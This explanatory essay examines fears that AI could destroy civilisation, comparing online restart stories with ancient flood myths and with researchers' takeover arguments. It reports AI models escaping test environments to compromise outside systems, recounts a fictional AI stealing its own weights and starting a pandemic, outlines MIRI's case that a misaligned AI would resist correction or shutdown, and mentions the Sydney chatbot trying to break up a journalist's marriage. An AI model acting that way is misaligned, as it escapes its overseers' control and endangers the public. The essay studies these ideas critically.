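# Public fears that AI could destroy civilisation and force a restart, and how such stories spread online

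## What the fear is about

Many people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will end human civilisation. Online, this fear often takes the form of a story in which people build a machine cleverer than they are, and it destroys or enslaves them. A few survivors then start again, usually with no memory of what went wrong. A six-panel web comic by MonkeyUser tells such a story. Humanity perfects AI, the AI perfects itself, and soon a cloud of electricity hangs over slaves dragging stone towards the pyramids. A solar flare then disables the AI. In the last panel, three people bow to an obelisk with the sun carved on it, and the hidden caption reads "this might not be the first time".

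In *Ancient AI thought experiment*, a post on the website Product Hunt, Will tells much the same story but makes the disaster a war. Millions of people die, the AI loses, and the humans who rebuild society eventually give the AI a second chance. Both tellers set the disaster in the distant past, as flood myths do, and hint that the same cycle is now repeating.

### Extinction, collapse and recovery

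"Wiped out" and "started over" describe different events, and it is hard to judge how bad the danger is, or decide what to do about it, without distinguishing between them.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. *Collapse* is the loss of most of a civilisation's population, institutions or technology, with some people surviving. *Recovery* is the rebuilding of a technological civilisation after a collapse. Recovery may not happen, and people living through the first years of a collapse could not tell whether it would.

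A disaster could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. If it killed 99% of people, roughly 80 million would survive, about as many as now live in Germany. That would be an appalling collapse, but the survivors could still have children, recover knowledge from libraries and begin to rebuild, which would be impossible if everyone died.

An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss includes collapse without recovery, in which a scattered population never advances beyond farming and hunting. It also includes a world where nobody dies but people permanently lose control of their own affairs. Collapse with recovery falls outside the definition because the loss is not permanent.

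Taken literally, the popular story does not describe an existential catastrophe under this definition, because humanity recovers. The enslavement in MonkeyUser's fourth panel would be one if it lasted, but the flare ends it, and people go on to have a religion, monuments and (if the caption is right) another attempt at AI. The deaths in such a story matter no less for that. The definition sorts outcomes only by whether humanity can recover from them.

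Legends about the past never end in human extinction, because someone had to survive to pass the story on. Anyone who reasons that "it happened before and here we are" is therefore considering only the catastrophes that left survivors.

"Wiped out, then restarted" is therefore a popular combination of two ideas, extinction and collapse with recovery. It is not a standard position in AI research. The most pessimistic people in the field, often known as doomers, fear a scenario with no recovery. Thelot (2026) describes it in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Engineers build a system smarter than the smartest humans, and it outwits them by deception, force or persuasion, gains enormous power and destroys everyone. Thelot is critical of this argument and finds such warnings more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy, but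 agrees with the doomers that the scenario ends with no survivors.

### Stories, frames and perceived risk

A *catastrophe narrative* is a story with a cause, a sequence of events and an outcome in which a society or all of humanity perishes. A *restart story* is a catastrophe narrative in which a few people survive and civilisation begins again, usually with the cause forgotten. A bare forecast ("a ten percent chance of extinction this century") is not a narrative because it has an outcome but no events leading to it.

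Some frightening stories about AI are about personal harm rather than catastrophe. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars about the stories that dominate public talk of AI. The scholars described two sorts of negative story. Some are "existentially spectacular", with a superintelligent machine that takes over, and others are "individually threatening", with AI as a danger to a person's livelihood or safety. The interviews are evidence of what experts believe the public hears, not of how common each sort of story is. The distinction still matters when reading polls, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI and someone who expects it to wipe out humanity will both say that AI worries them.

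A *frame* is the selection a telling makes of cause, culprit, victim and remedy, which steers how the audience judges the matter. In some of the security incidents that alarmed many AI scientists in 2026, AI models got out of poorly sealed test environments and compromised computer systems outside, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. These incidents can be framed in three ways, and the framing changes what the audience fears and whom it wants to restrain. If the culprit is the machine, the natural remedy is to stop building such machines. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, which makes the culprit whoever built the test environment and the remedy a more secure one. Hinton and Bengio, with some 400 other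 scientists, also want more secure test environments, but they do not trust voluntary promises from the companies, so their remedy is an international body to set the standards.

Restart stories can also differ in what causes the collapse. *The Age of Forgetting* (Pinheiro, 2026) is a piece of science fiction in which civilisation falls after centuries of dependence on technology and people have to rediscover what their ancestors knew. Pinheiro takes the idea from E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), where humanity has entrusted nearly everything to a vast Machine and cannot live once it breaks down. This kind of collapse doesn't require a machine to attack anyone. A reader would conclude that people should keep old skills alive, but those skills would not help against the machine in MonkeyUser's comic.

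Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that the attacking machine comes to mind so readily because people habitually attribute human emotions and drives to machines, which have neither. That seems a fair criticism of the idea that AI hates or resents people, but it does much less to weaken the case that AI is dangerous. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thelot retells, a system built to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources, including people, without any malice.

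People fear both what humans might do with AI and what AI might do on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. People who work on the subject also worry about both. Nikola Jurkovic, a staff member at METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote an open letter to his family on the social network X. Sakshi Post's *AI's Rapid Growth Raises Fears Over Jobs, Safety and Humanity's Future* reports that he warned of AI systems that attack critical infrastructure, criminals who use AI to make biological weapons, and governments that hand machines too much control over important decisions. Each of these dangers would need a different remedy.

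*Risk perception* is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be. A questionnaire can measure it whether or not the danger is real. It is distinct from an expert estimate, though the distinction is less clear for AI. An engineer can estimate the risk of a bridge failing from records of past failures. No such record exists for extinction by AI, so experts also have to rely on judgement, and they disagree widely. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Alongside its own survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) cited estimates from prominent figures that ranged from 2 percent to over 90. The survey's median American respondent gave a 15 percent chance of extinction by 2100, well inside that range. A high number alone therefore does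 not show that the public's perception is mistaken.

### How the fear became a mass subject

Stories of a machine takeover were familiar long before most people had used a chatbot. When Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars in the summer of 2020, the scholars already treated the dominant stories about AI as established. In 2023, new people became willing to voice the fear in public.

On 30 May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the main signatories, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of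 Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

The Center kept the statement short on purpose. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help them do so. Because the statement includes no mechanism, date or culprit, people who disagree about all three can also sign it. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions a person can express without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

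The sentence groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already try to manage together, but doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone. Hendrycks drew the parallel with nuclear war in the press release, arguing that the world had cooperated to reduce that risk and now needed to make the same effort on AI. Rethink Priorities polled American adults on the sentence within four days and estimated that 59 percent of the population agreed with it, though most people reported little worry about AI in their daily lives.

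The signatories of 2023 were talking about future systems. By the late summer of 2026, there had been real incidents, including the escapes from test environments, and the argument had shifted to what companies had failed to contain. Some companies responded publicly. Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, which its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, later cited as evidence of the company's attention to safety, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures, which had no formal means of enforcement, according to CNA.

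In a Quinnipiac University Poll survey released on 30 September, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The pollster introduced the results by citing "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and the debate over safety and economic advantage as the United States and China race to develop AI. The survey followed a period of such news, so a poll from a quieter month would be a better guide to what people think unprompted.

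The news continued in October and November, too late to explain the answers people gave in September. On 13 October the 400 or so scientists, from 34 countries, published their open letter. They asked for a registry of serious security incidents, which they thought should eventually be public, and for the most advanced models to start out "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, also linked the letter to the recent run of cybersecurity incidents. The fear has meanwhile reached outlets with no particular interest in policy. Bored Panda, an entertainment site, published *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could End Humanity*, which promises five "chilling" scenarios.

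On 22 November, Wang himself wrote on X that superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across the board, "is arriving". *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he posted this after Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and nobody had checked the proof when Wang wrote. Wang found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improves itself without limit, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

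In the passages that Giella and TheWrap quote, Wang says he strongly believes a good future is possible if the industry leaves its "default path", and he does not describe a ruined civilisation or a band of survivors. Others called for stronger measures within the day. Common Dreams reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress from Arizona, responded to the post by calling for a pause on advanced AI development and an outright ban on superintelligence.

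## Stories of a civilisation destroyed and begun again

The restart story has six steps: people overreach, someone receives a warning, a disaster destroys their world, a few people survive, the survivors begin again, and their descendants forget what happened. All six steps are ancient, but each of the famous old texts lacks at least one. MonkeyUser's comic also lacks the warning.

Most of the plot of these stories comes from four texts from the ancient Near East and Greece. *Atrahasis*, a Babylonian epic whose most complete surviving copy dates from about 1650 BC, tells the story of a flood. The *Epic of Gilgamesh* retells it on its eleventh clay tablet. Chapters 6 to 9 of Genesis tell the story of Noah. In Plato's dialogue *Timaeus*, written about 360 BC, an Egyptian priest explains why the Greeks know so little about their own past.

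| Step | *Atrahasis* | *Gilgamesh*, tablet XI | Genesis 6–9 | *Timaeus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | Too many noisy people | No reason given | Wickedness and violence | None |
| Warning | To one man, in secret | To one man, in secret | To Noah | None |
| Destruction | Flood, after plague, drought and famine | Flood | Flood | Fires and floods, again and again |
| Remnant | One household and animals | One household, animals and craftsmen | Noah's family and animals | Herdsmen in the mountains |
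| New beginning | With limits on births | Not described | With new laws and a promise | From scratch, without writing |
| Forgetting | None | Only the survivors know the full story | None | Complete, except in Egypt |

### Floods that correct a mistake

In *Atrahasis* the gods make human beings to save themselves work. The lesser gods, tired of digging the Tigris and the Euphrates, burn their tools and surround the house of Enlil, their chief. The great gods settle the strike by killing one of the rebels and mixing his flesh and blood with clay to make humans, who will do the digging instead. In the translation in Livius' *The Epic of Atraḥasis*, the goddess who shaped them adds that the gods have also "bestowed clamor upon mankind".

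After 1,200 years, people have become so numerous and noisy that the god Enlil cannot sleep, and he orders a plague. Enki, a cleverer god who takes the humans' side, advises a man called Atrahasis that everyone should stop praying to their own gods and make offerings to the plague god instead. The plague god is so ashamed that he relents. The same trick ends a drought 1,200 years later. Enlil's third attempt is a famine, and by its sixth year families are eating their children, according to *The Story of Atrahasis*, a university retelling. Enlil finally decides on a flood and makes Enki swear not to interfere. Enki warns Atrahasis anyway, but technically keeps his oath by speaking to the wall of Atrahasis' hut.

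In this story, the gods made a creature to save themselves labour, it multiplied, and they could not control the side effects. Nobody in it tries to rival the gods. Modern stories about AI keep the same relationship, but humans are now the makers and the machine is the creature they cannot control.

Tikva Frymer-Kensky, a scholar of the Bible and the ancient Near East, thought the most important part of the Atrahasis epic came after the flood. In a 1978 article excerpted in COJS's *Atrahasis Epic*, she points out that the flood does not solve the overpopulation that caused it. The gods discover, through hunger and thirst, that they need people to feed them. Enki then introduces permanent limits on births. Some women will be barren, a demon will snatch babies from their mothers, and certain priestesses must remain childless. On her reading, these sorrows are necessary for humanity's survival,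 because without them the population would grow out of control again.

The world therefore begins again under different rules. In the popular AI story, by contrast, the survivors repeat the mistake because they never learned what it was.

*Gilgamesh* takes over the flood from *Atrahasis*, at times almost word for word, but leaves out noise as the reason for it. In the text given in Livius' *The Great Flood*, the hearts of the great gods move them to send it. Ea, as Enki is called here, again warns one man through a wall. This time he also tells the man, Ut-napishtim, to lie to his neighbours by saying that Enlil has turned against him and that bread and wheat will rain down on the city once he has gone. The neighbours help him build the boat, and even the children carry pitch.

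Ut-napishtim takes aboard his family, animals and "persons of every skill and craft", so practical knowledge survives the flood (A. R. George's translation, SOAS, *The Epic of Gilgameš, Standard Version, Tablet XI*). Afterwards Ea rebukes Enlil for acting without thought. Ea says Enlil should have punished only the offenders, and could have sent a lion, a wolf, a famine or a plague if he wanted fewer people. Ea is distinguishing disasters that kill many people from one that leaves nobody, much like the distinction between collapse and extinction. Enlil then makes Ut-napishtim and his wife immortal and settles them far away, where Gilgamesh has to travel to hear what happened.

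In Genesis, the flood has a moral cause. God sees that people are wicked and that violence fills the earth, and he warns Noah, who builds the ark. These chapters don't mention Noah warning anyone else, though later tradition made him a preacher. After the flood, God forbids murder and tells the survivors to be fruitful and multiply, which is nearly the opposite of Enki's remedy. Frymer-Kensky still saw the same structure in both stories, in which a flood answers a serious fault in creation and a new order corrects it. In Genesis, God also promises never to send such a flood again, and the rainbow serves to remind him of that promise.

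### A disaster that destroys the record

The idea that people forget earlier destructions comes from Plato's *Timaeus*. In it, Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, visits Egypt and tries to get the priests talking by telling them the oldest Greek traditions, including the flood that the couple Deucalion and Pyrrha survived. A very old priest replies that the Greeks are always children, and that they remember one flood although there have been many.

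He says that fire and water destroy most of humankind at long intervals. Fire kills the people in high, dry places and spares those who live by rivers. A flood sweeps the cities into the sea and leaves only herdsmen in the mountains, who cannot read or write. Their descendants have to learn writing and the other arts of city life again, and then the next flood comes. Egypt escapes both disasters because of the Nile, so its temples alone have kept a continuous record.

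This passage does not present the disaster as a punishment. The kings of Atlantis attack Europe and Asia out of insolence, but the earthquakes and floods that later sink their island also swallow the Athenian warriors who had beaten them. In the *Critias*, a sequel that Plato left unfinished, Zeus does decide to punish Atlantis. Most classicists think Plato invented the episode. Harland (2022) points out in *Egyptian wisdom* that it flatters Plato's own city, since the secret in the Egyptian archives is that an earlier Athens surpassed everyone, including the Egyptians.

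Plato's priest makes two kinds of argument that reappear in online theories about lost civilisations. First, he treats a myth as the garbled memory of a physical event. The Greeks tell of Phaethon, who lost control of the sun's chariot and burned the earth, and the priest says the story really describes a shift in the heavenly bodies. Second, he explains the lack of evidence by saying that the disaster destroyed it. This argument can protect almost any claim about the past from refutation. The priest does say, however, that written records exist, and he offers to go through them with Solon.

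### Tools that turn on their owners

The ancient story closest to a machine uprising is in the *Popol Vuh*, the sacred history of the K'iche' Maya of highland Guatemala. K'iche' authors wrote it down in the 1550s, a generation after the Spanish conquest. It survives in a copy that Francisco Ximénez, a Dominican friar, made at the start of the eighteenth century.

In the Popol Vuh, the gods want creatures who can speak, remember their makers and honour them. Their first attempt, the animals, can only squawk and howl. Their second, a body of mud, falls apart in water. They then carve people from wood, who talk, have children and spread across the earth, but have no understanding and do not remember who made them. The gods send a flood, and the wooden people's own dogs, turkeys, pots, griddles and grinding stones attack them. The dogs complain of beatings and hunger, and the pots of being burned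 on the fire. The grinding stones, their faces worn down by daily use, say they will now grind their owners. The wooden people try to hide, but their houses collapse, the trees throw them off and the caves close. The monkeys in the forest are what remains of them.

This episode resembles a machine revolt in that things people made for their own use destroy them. But the tools are taking revenge for ill-treatment, and they do not become cleverer or more powerful than their owners. The wooden people's offence is neglecting their makers and everything that served them. A reader who took the episode as advice about AI would conclude that people should treat it well, rather than that they should keep it under control.

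A later episode is closer to the fear of superintelligence. The gods finally make people from maize. These people can see everything in the sky and on the earth, and they thank their makers for it. The gods worry that such creatures will be their equals, so they cloud their eyes, as breath clouds a mirror, until they can see only what is close. The gods limit the maize people's abilities as a precaution, although the maize people have done nothing wrong.

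The Huarochirí manuscript, a collection of traditions written in Quechua around 1600 in the mountains east of Lima, has a much barer version of the revolt. The sun dies and darkness lasts for five days. Rocks knock against each other, mortars and grinding stones eat people, and llamas start to herd their owners. The manuscript gives no cause for the revolt and describes hardly any aftermath. In a separate chapter, a llama warns its owner of a flood. It refuses to eat because it knows the sea will overflow in five days, and it leads him to a mountain top already crowded with animals. He is the only human survivor, and people multiply again from him.

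Both texts were written after the Spanish conquest, when missionaries had already brought the story of Noah to the Americas. The compiler of the Huarochirí manuscript himself notes that Christians identify the flood with Noah's and the five days of darkness with the death of Christ. The floods may therefore draw partly on the Bible, but the rebellious tools probably do not, because Moche artists on the coast of Peru painted objects attacking people centuries before the Spanish arrived.

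### One ending or many

Some of these traditions describe catastrophe as recurring. The Aztecs believed that jaguars, wind, a rain of fire and a flood had in turn destroyed four earlier ages, or suns, and that earthquakes would end the fifth, their own. In Hindu cosmology the world declines through four ages, is renewed, and then goes through the same sequence again. The fires and floods Plato described also return at intervals.

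In Genesis, God promises not to send a second flood. The Book of Revelation describes one last catastrophe, a judgement, and a new heaven and earth, after which history as people know it ends.

The distinction affects what a listener might do. Nobody can prevent the next flood in the *Timaeus*, so the sensible precaution is to keep records somewhere safe. If a catastrophe happens only once and depends on how people behave, they have a reason to change their behaviour. Most AI restart stories mix the two. They blame the disaster on something people chose to build, but also hint, as the comic's caption does, that people will always build it.

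### The plot with a machine in it

The MonkeyUser comic was in circulation by 17 April 2026, when an anonymous web page reproduced it under the name "Circle of AI Life". Its machine can enslave humanity but fails to prepare for a solar flare. Readers of a copy on a discussion site criticised this as a weak point, and one found it surprising that such an AI could not see the flare coming. The flare matters to the plot, though, because if people had beaten the machine themselves, they would have known what it was and probably how it worked. Because the sun defeats it instead, they learn to worship the sun.

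Another reader called the comic the backstory of *Dune* without the sun god. In Frank Herbert's 1965 novel, humanity fought a long war against thinking machines, the Butlerian Jihad, thousands of years before the story opens. The stories are similar, but Herbert's people, unlike the comic's, remember what happened. Their scripture forbids making a machine in the likeness of a human mind, and they train people to do the work of computers. The culprit is also different, as a character in the novel explains that people handed their thinking over to machines, which let other people with machines enslave them.

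A third reader quoted a line used in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009), that everything has happened before and will happen again. The series is probably the closest match to the comic in popular fiction. Humans build intelligent robots, which rebel and destroy the humans' worlds. The last survivors reach a prehistoric Earth, where they give up their technology. The final scene shows robots in a modern city.

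*A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), by Walter M. Miller Jr., has no AI, but it has shaped many later restart stories. Nuclear war, which the survivors call the Flame Deluge, destroys civilisation. Mobs then kill the educated and burn books, while an order of monks copies what it can save, including technical diagrams that the monks no longer understand. Science returns after about twelve centuries, and a second nuclear war follows some six centuries later. The monks never forget the first war, but their memory of it doesn't prevent the second, which casts doubt on any story in which people repeat a disaster only because they have forgotten it.

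In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), self-replicating military robots escape control and consume all life on Earth, leaving no survivors to rebuild. A second AI, which scientists built for this purpose before they died, eventually shuts down the robots, restores the atmosphere and raises new humans from stored embryos. It was also supposed to teach them everything their ancestors knew, but the businessman whose company made the robots had erased the archive, so the new people grow up as tribes among ruins they cannot explain.

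### The claim that it really happened

Some people online present the plot as history, or half pretend to. *The Ancient AI cycle dossier*, the page that reused the comic, sets out a theory in five phases. It claims that ancient temples and cities look like circuit boards because they were circuits, which drew energy from the planet. In this account, an artificial intelligence ran them and ruled the people who had built or served it. A solar flare then shut it down, and later people took the dead hardware for sacred ruins. According to the theory, modern AI is the start of the next cycle.

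The page carries a label describing all this as speculative and not established history. Its working notes, also titled *Ancient AI cycle dossier*, describe the project as "entertainment-first" and specify a visible disclaimer, no invented evidence and no apologies for the theory. They trace the idea to a TikTok video containing the claim that AI built the pyramids, followed by an admission that this is "purely speculation". The notes also list older forum threads and articles as further reading. Judging by their titles, these are about temples that resemble circuit boards, and none mentions AI. Someone seems to have added the machine ruler to an existing theory.

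The evidence offered is almost entirely visual. From above, the Mexican city of Teotihuacan looks something like a motherboard. But straight lines and right angles suit both street plans and circuit boards, because both have to connect many repeated units without wasting space. The dossier itself quotes the archaeologist Ivan Šprajc, who found that the builders of Teotihuacan deliberately aligned it with astronomical events. He and the theory's supporters agree that the layout is no accident, but disagree about whether human planners are enough to explain it.

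The dates are a worse problem for the theory. The Great Pyramid at Giza dates from about 2500 BC, Teotihuacan from the first centuries AD, and the labyrinth in the floor of Chartres cathedral, also cited as evidence, from the thirteenth century. One flare could not have shut down a machine whose parts were built over more than 3,500 years. Medieval France also left plenty of written records, and somebody would have mentioned a ruling AI in them.

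Plato was right that Egypt kept old documents, and some of them record how the Great Pyramid was built. In 2013 archaeologists at Wadi al-Jarf, on the Red Sea coast, found papyri from the reign of Khufu, for whom the pyramid was built. The papyri include the logbook of an official named Merer, whose crew carried limestone by boat to Giza.

In *The Silurian hypothesis* (2018), the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether an industrial civilisation could have existed millions of years ago without our knowing, and what traces a geologist could find. The paper is named after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. A geologist would be unlikely to find buildings or machines, because cities cover less than one percent of the Earth's surface, very little fossilises, and erosion and the movement of the crust destroy old land surfaces.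 The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old.

Chemical traces would last longer. Burning fossil fuels changes the ratio of carbon isotopes in new sediment. Artificial fertiliser alters the nitrogen, mining and industry spread unusual metals, and plastics and other synthetic compounds settle on the sea floor. Nuclear weapons or reactors could add plutonium-244, which has a half-life of about 80 million years. Geologists would find these signals together in one thin layer. Some natural events, such as a rapid warming about 56 million years ago, left part of the same pattern, which is why Schmidt and Frank thought the question worth asking. They strongly doubted that any earlier industrial civilisation had existed.

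Believers in a lost machine age can easily misuse this paper, which deals with what might disappear over millions of years, from a time before humans existed. In the ancient-AI theory, humans built the machine within the last few thousand years, and much survives from that period. Archaeologists routinely recover beads, seeds and campfire ash far older than the pyramids, and Greenland's ice still holds lead from Roman smelting. An AI able to rule the planet would have needed mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. A flare that burned out the electronics would have left the copper, glass and silicon in the ground, but nobody has found any such remains.

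Extreme solar storms have happened. One is the most likely cause of a sudden jump in carbon-14 that scientists have found in tree rings from AD 774–775. This shows that a solar storm like the one in the story is possible, but it isn't evidence that the machine the storm supposedly disabled ever existed.

### The flood as a picture of progress

Writers on AI also use the flood as a metaphor for computers gradually matching human abilities, with no lost civilisation involved. In his 1998 essay *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Improving computers were water slowly rising over this landscape. He wrote that the water had already driven out human calculators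 and record clerks, had now reached the foothills, and at the same rate would cover the peaks within another half century.

Moravec imagined a flood covering the things that people do better than computers. He proposed that people build arks and take up a seafaring life. He was an enthusiast who expected humanity to adapt and join the machines. Unlike in many flood myths, no god sends the water and nobody has to drown. The water also doesn't recede, so there is no dry land on which to restart.

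Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, used the image of a flood in *Prophecies of the Flood* (2025). The prophets are people inside AI companies who say that a flood of machine intelligence is close. Mollick grants that they have reasons to exaggerate, but he thinks recent progress makes the claim too plausible to ignore, and he wants workplaces, schools and governments to prepare. He thinks the flood could do good or harm, depending on what people do with it.

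Someone who knows the story of Noah can easily take both writers to be predicting mass death. Moravec uses the image of rising water to argue about how many tasks machines will master, and how fast. The image is not evidence about whether those machines would kill anyone.

### AI talk as apocalyptic religion

Moravec is also central to the work of Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compares the popular books of Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and finds the same pattern in both. The writers feel alienated from the present world, expect a radically better one to replace it soon, and believe that people will enter it in new, purified bodies. God provides these bodies in the ancient texts, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to get them by moving their minds into machines. Geraci's main subject was the promise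 of AI, and his comparison applies most directly to people who look forward to it.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who has done fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in superintelligence, extended the comparison to fear. Her 2019 article in *Zygon* describes discussions that expressed both existential hope and existential despair about the same expected event. The Book of Revelation was similarly meant to terrify some readers and console others.

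Thelot goes further, inferring from the likeness between warnings about AI and stories of the end times that the warnings deserve less attention from policymakers. The essay divides the typical end-times story into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a period of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. Each stage has a counterpart in talk about AI. For example, mass unemployment is the suffering, the researcher who makes superintelligence safe is the rescuer, and a world of abundance is the utopia.

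Thelot's AI version fits the religious pattern less closely than it seems to. In the religious pattern the prophecy is a warning of disaster, whereas in the AI version it is a promise that technology will free people from their mortal bodies. To fill all six stages, Thelot has to combine the beliefs of two opposing camps, taking the promise and the utopia from the optimists and the danger from the pessimists. The scenario that the pessimists fear most stops at the fourth stage, with everyone dead.

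The warnings could fit the plot perfectly and still be true. How a belief arose, or what it resembles, doesn't settle whether it is true. Thelot's essay describes an approaching asteroid as a secular version of the moment of danger, and scientists who divert it as the rescue. A real asteroid on course for Earth would fit that plot exactly, and it would still be sensible to calculate its orbit.

Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world, most of them religious. The list is a fair reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the date from scripture or revelation. It is much weaker evidence against predictions based on how a particular technology behaves, and if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would have been left to record it.

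The comparison can still be useful. People who grew up with stories of judgement and rescue may find an AI apocalypse plausible before they have heard any argument for it, but they may also dismiss such an argument too quickly because it sounds like a sermon. Thelot's question about who would be saved is also worth asking, whatever the odds of catastrophe. A god chooses the survivors in the old flood stories, but Thelot suspects that in the AI version places on the ark will go to those who can afford them.

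## How the restart story differs from researchers' arguments

In the best-known argument that AI will destroy humanity, nobody survives to restart civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. They fear a future superintelligence that could out-think all of humanity together, and neither thinks that today's chatbots could kill everyone.

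Other researchers describe slower catastrophes in which no machine needs to attack anyone. These also lack the ending of MonkeyUser's comic, in which the machine is gone and people start again.

### The argument for a takeover

In outline, the book's case has six premises:

1. Someone will build a superintelligence unless governments prevent it.
2. It will pursue goals, and will find ways round whatever blocks them.
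3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
4. Almost any such goal will give it reason to seize the Earth's resources and get rid of people.
5. It will be able to do so.
6. Humanity will not get a second chance to build it correctly.

If all six are true, the first superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence because companies are openly trying to build it, AI can speed up AI research, and nothing in physics restricts intelligence to brains, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book. They don't give a date for its arrival.

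In this argument, an AI can have a "goal" without having feelings. MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the same case, gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that switches plans when an opponent blocks one and keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does. An AI that could run a large project for months would need the same persistence. If it had the wrong goal, people trying to correct that goal or switch the AI off would be another obstacle.

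On this view, the goals are likely to be wrong because developers do not write them. Developers start with billions of random numbers, and an automated process adjusts these until the system gives good answers. Nobody can read the finished numbers and tell how the system will behave somewhere new. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells the book's comparison with evolution. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, and so humans developed a taste for sugar. They later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. A system rewarded for pleasing people might similarly end up with a goal that only resembles pleasing them. With enough power, it might drug people to make them express happiness.

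A superintelligence could kill people without hating them, like the machine in Bostrom's paperclip example, much as humans destroy orangutans' forests for the land without wishing the animals harm. MIRI adds that it might also have a reason to kill people deliberately, because humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival with different goals.

To show why humans would lose, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than anyone alive, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but still expects them to win easily. Self-copying machines might then produce enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

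The book also tells a story about an AI named Sable. Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make it work), runs a copy where nobody is watching, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself, invents microscopic factories and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

The last premise is that engineers could not learn from their mistakes with a system strong enough to take over. They can safely test weaker systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that those tests reveal little about the stronger one, and that nobody would survive to learn from its failure. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon and aggressively.

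### Where critics disagree

People who argue about existential risk from AI mostly agree that extinction would be terrible. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about that risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, but the book's reviewers dispute much the same points.

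Kraus doubts the comparison with evolution, because evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check the results and make changes. In another review, *More Was Possible*, Collier adds that current systems learn from human writing and that their bad behaviour has had familiar motives. The book's example of an alien mind is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier thinks Sydney behaved more like a jealous ex-girlfriend than an alien, and points out that developers have since made such outbursts very rare. But Collier doubts that the same fixes would work on much more capable systems, so the objection weakens the book's evidence more than its conclusion.

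The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the premise about motive. She said in an interview that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. A very clever machine would surely know that people do not want to die, but whether that knowledge would affect its actions depends on its goals, and those goals are what is in dispute.

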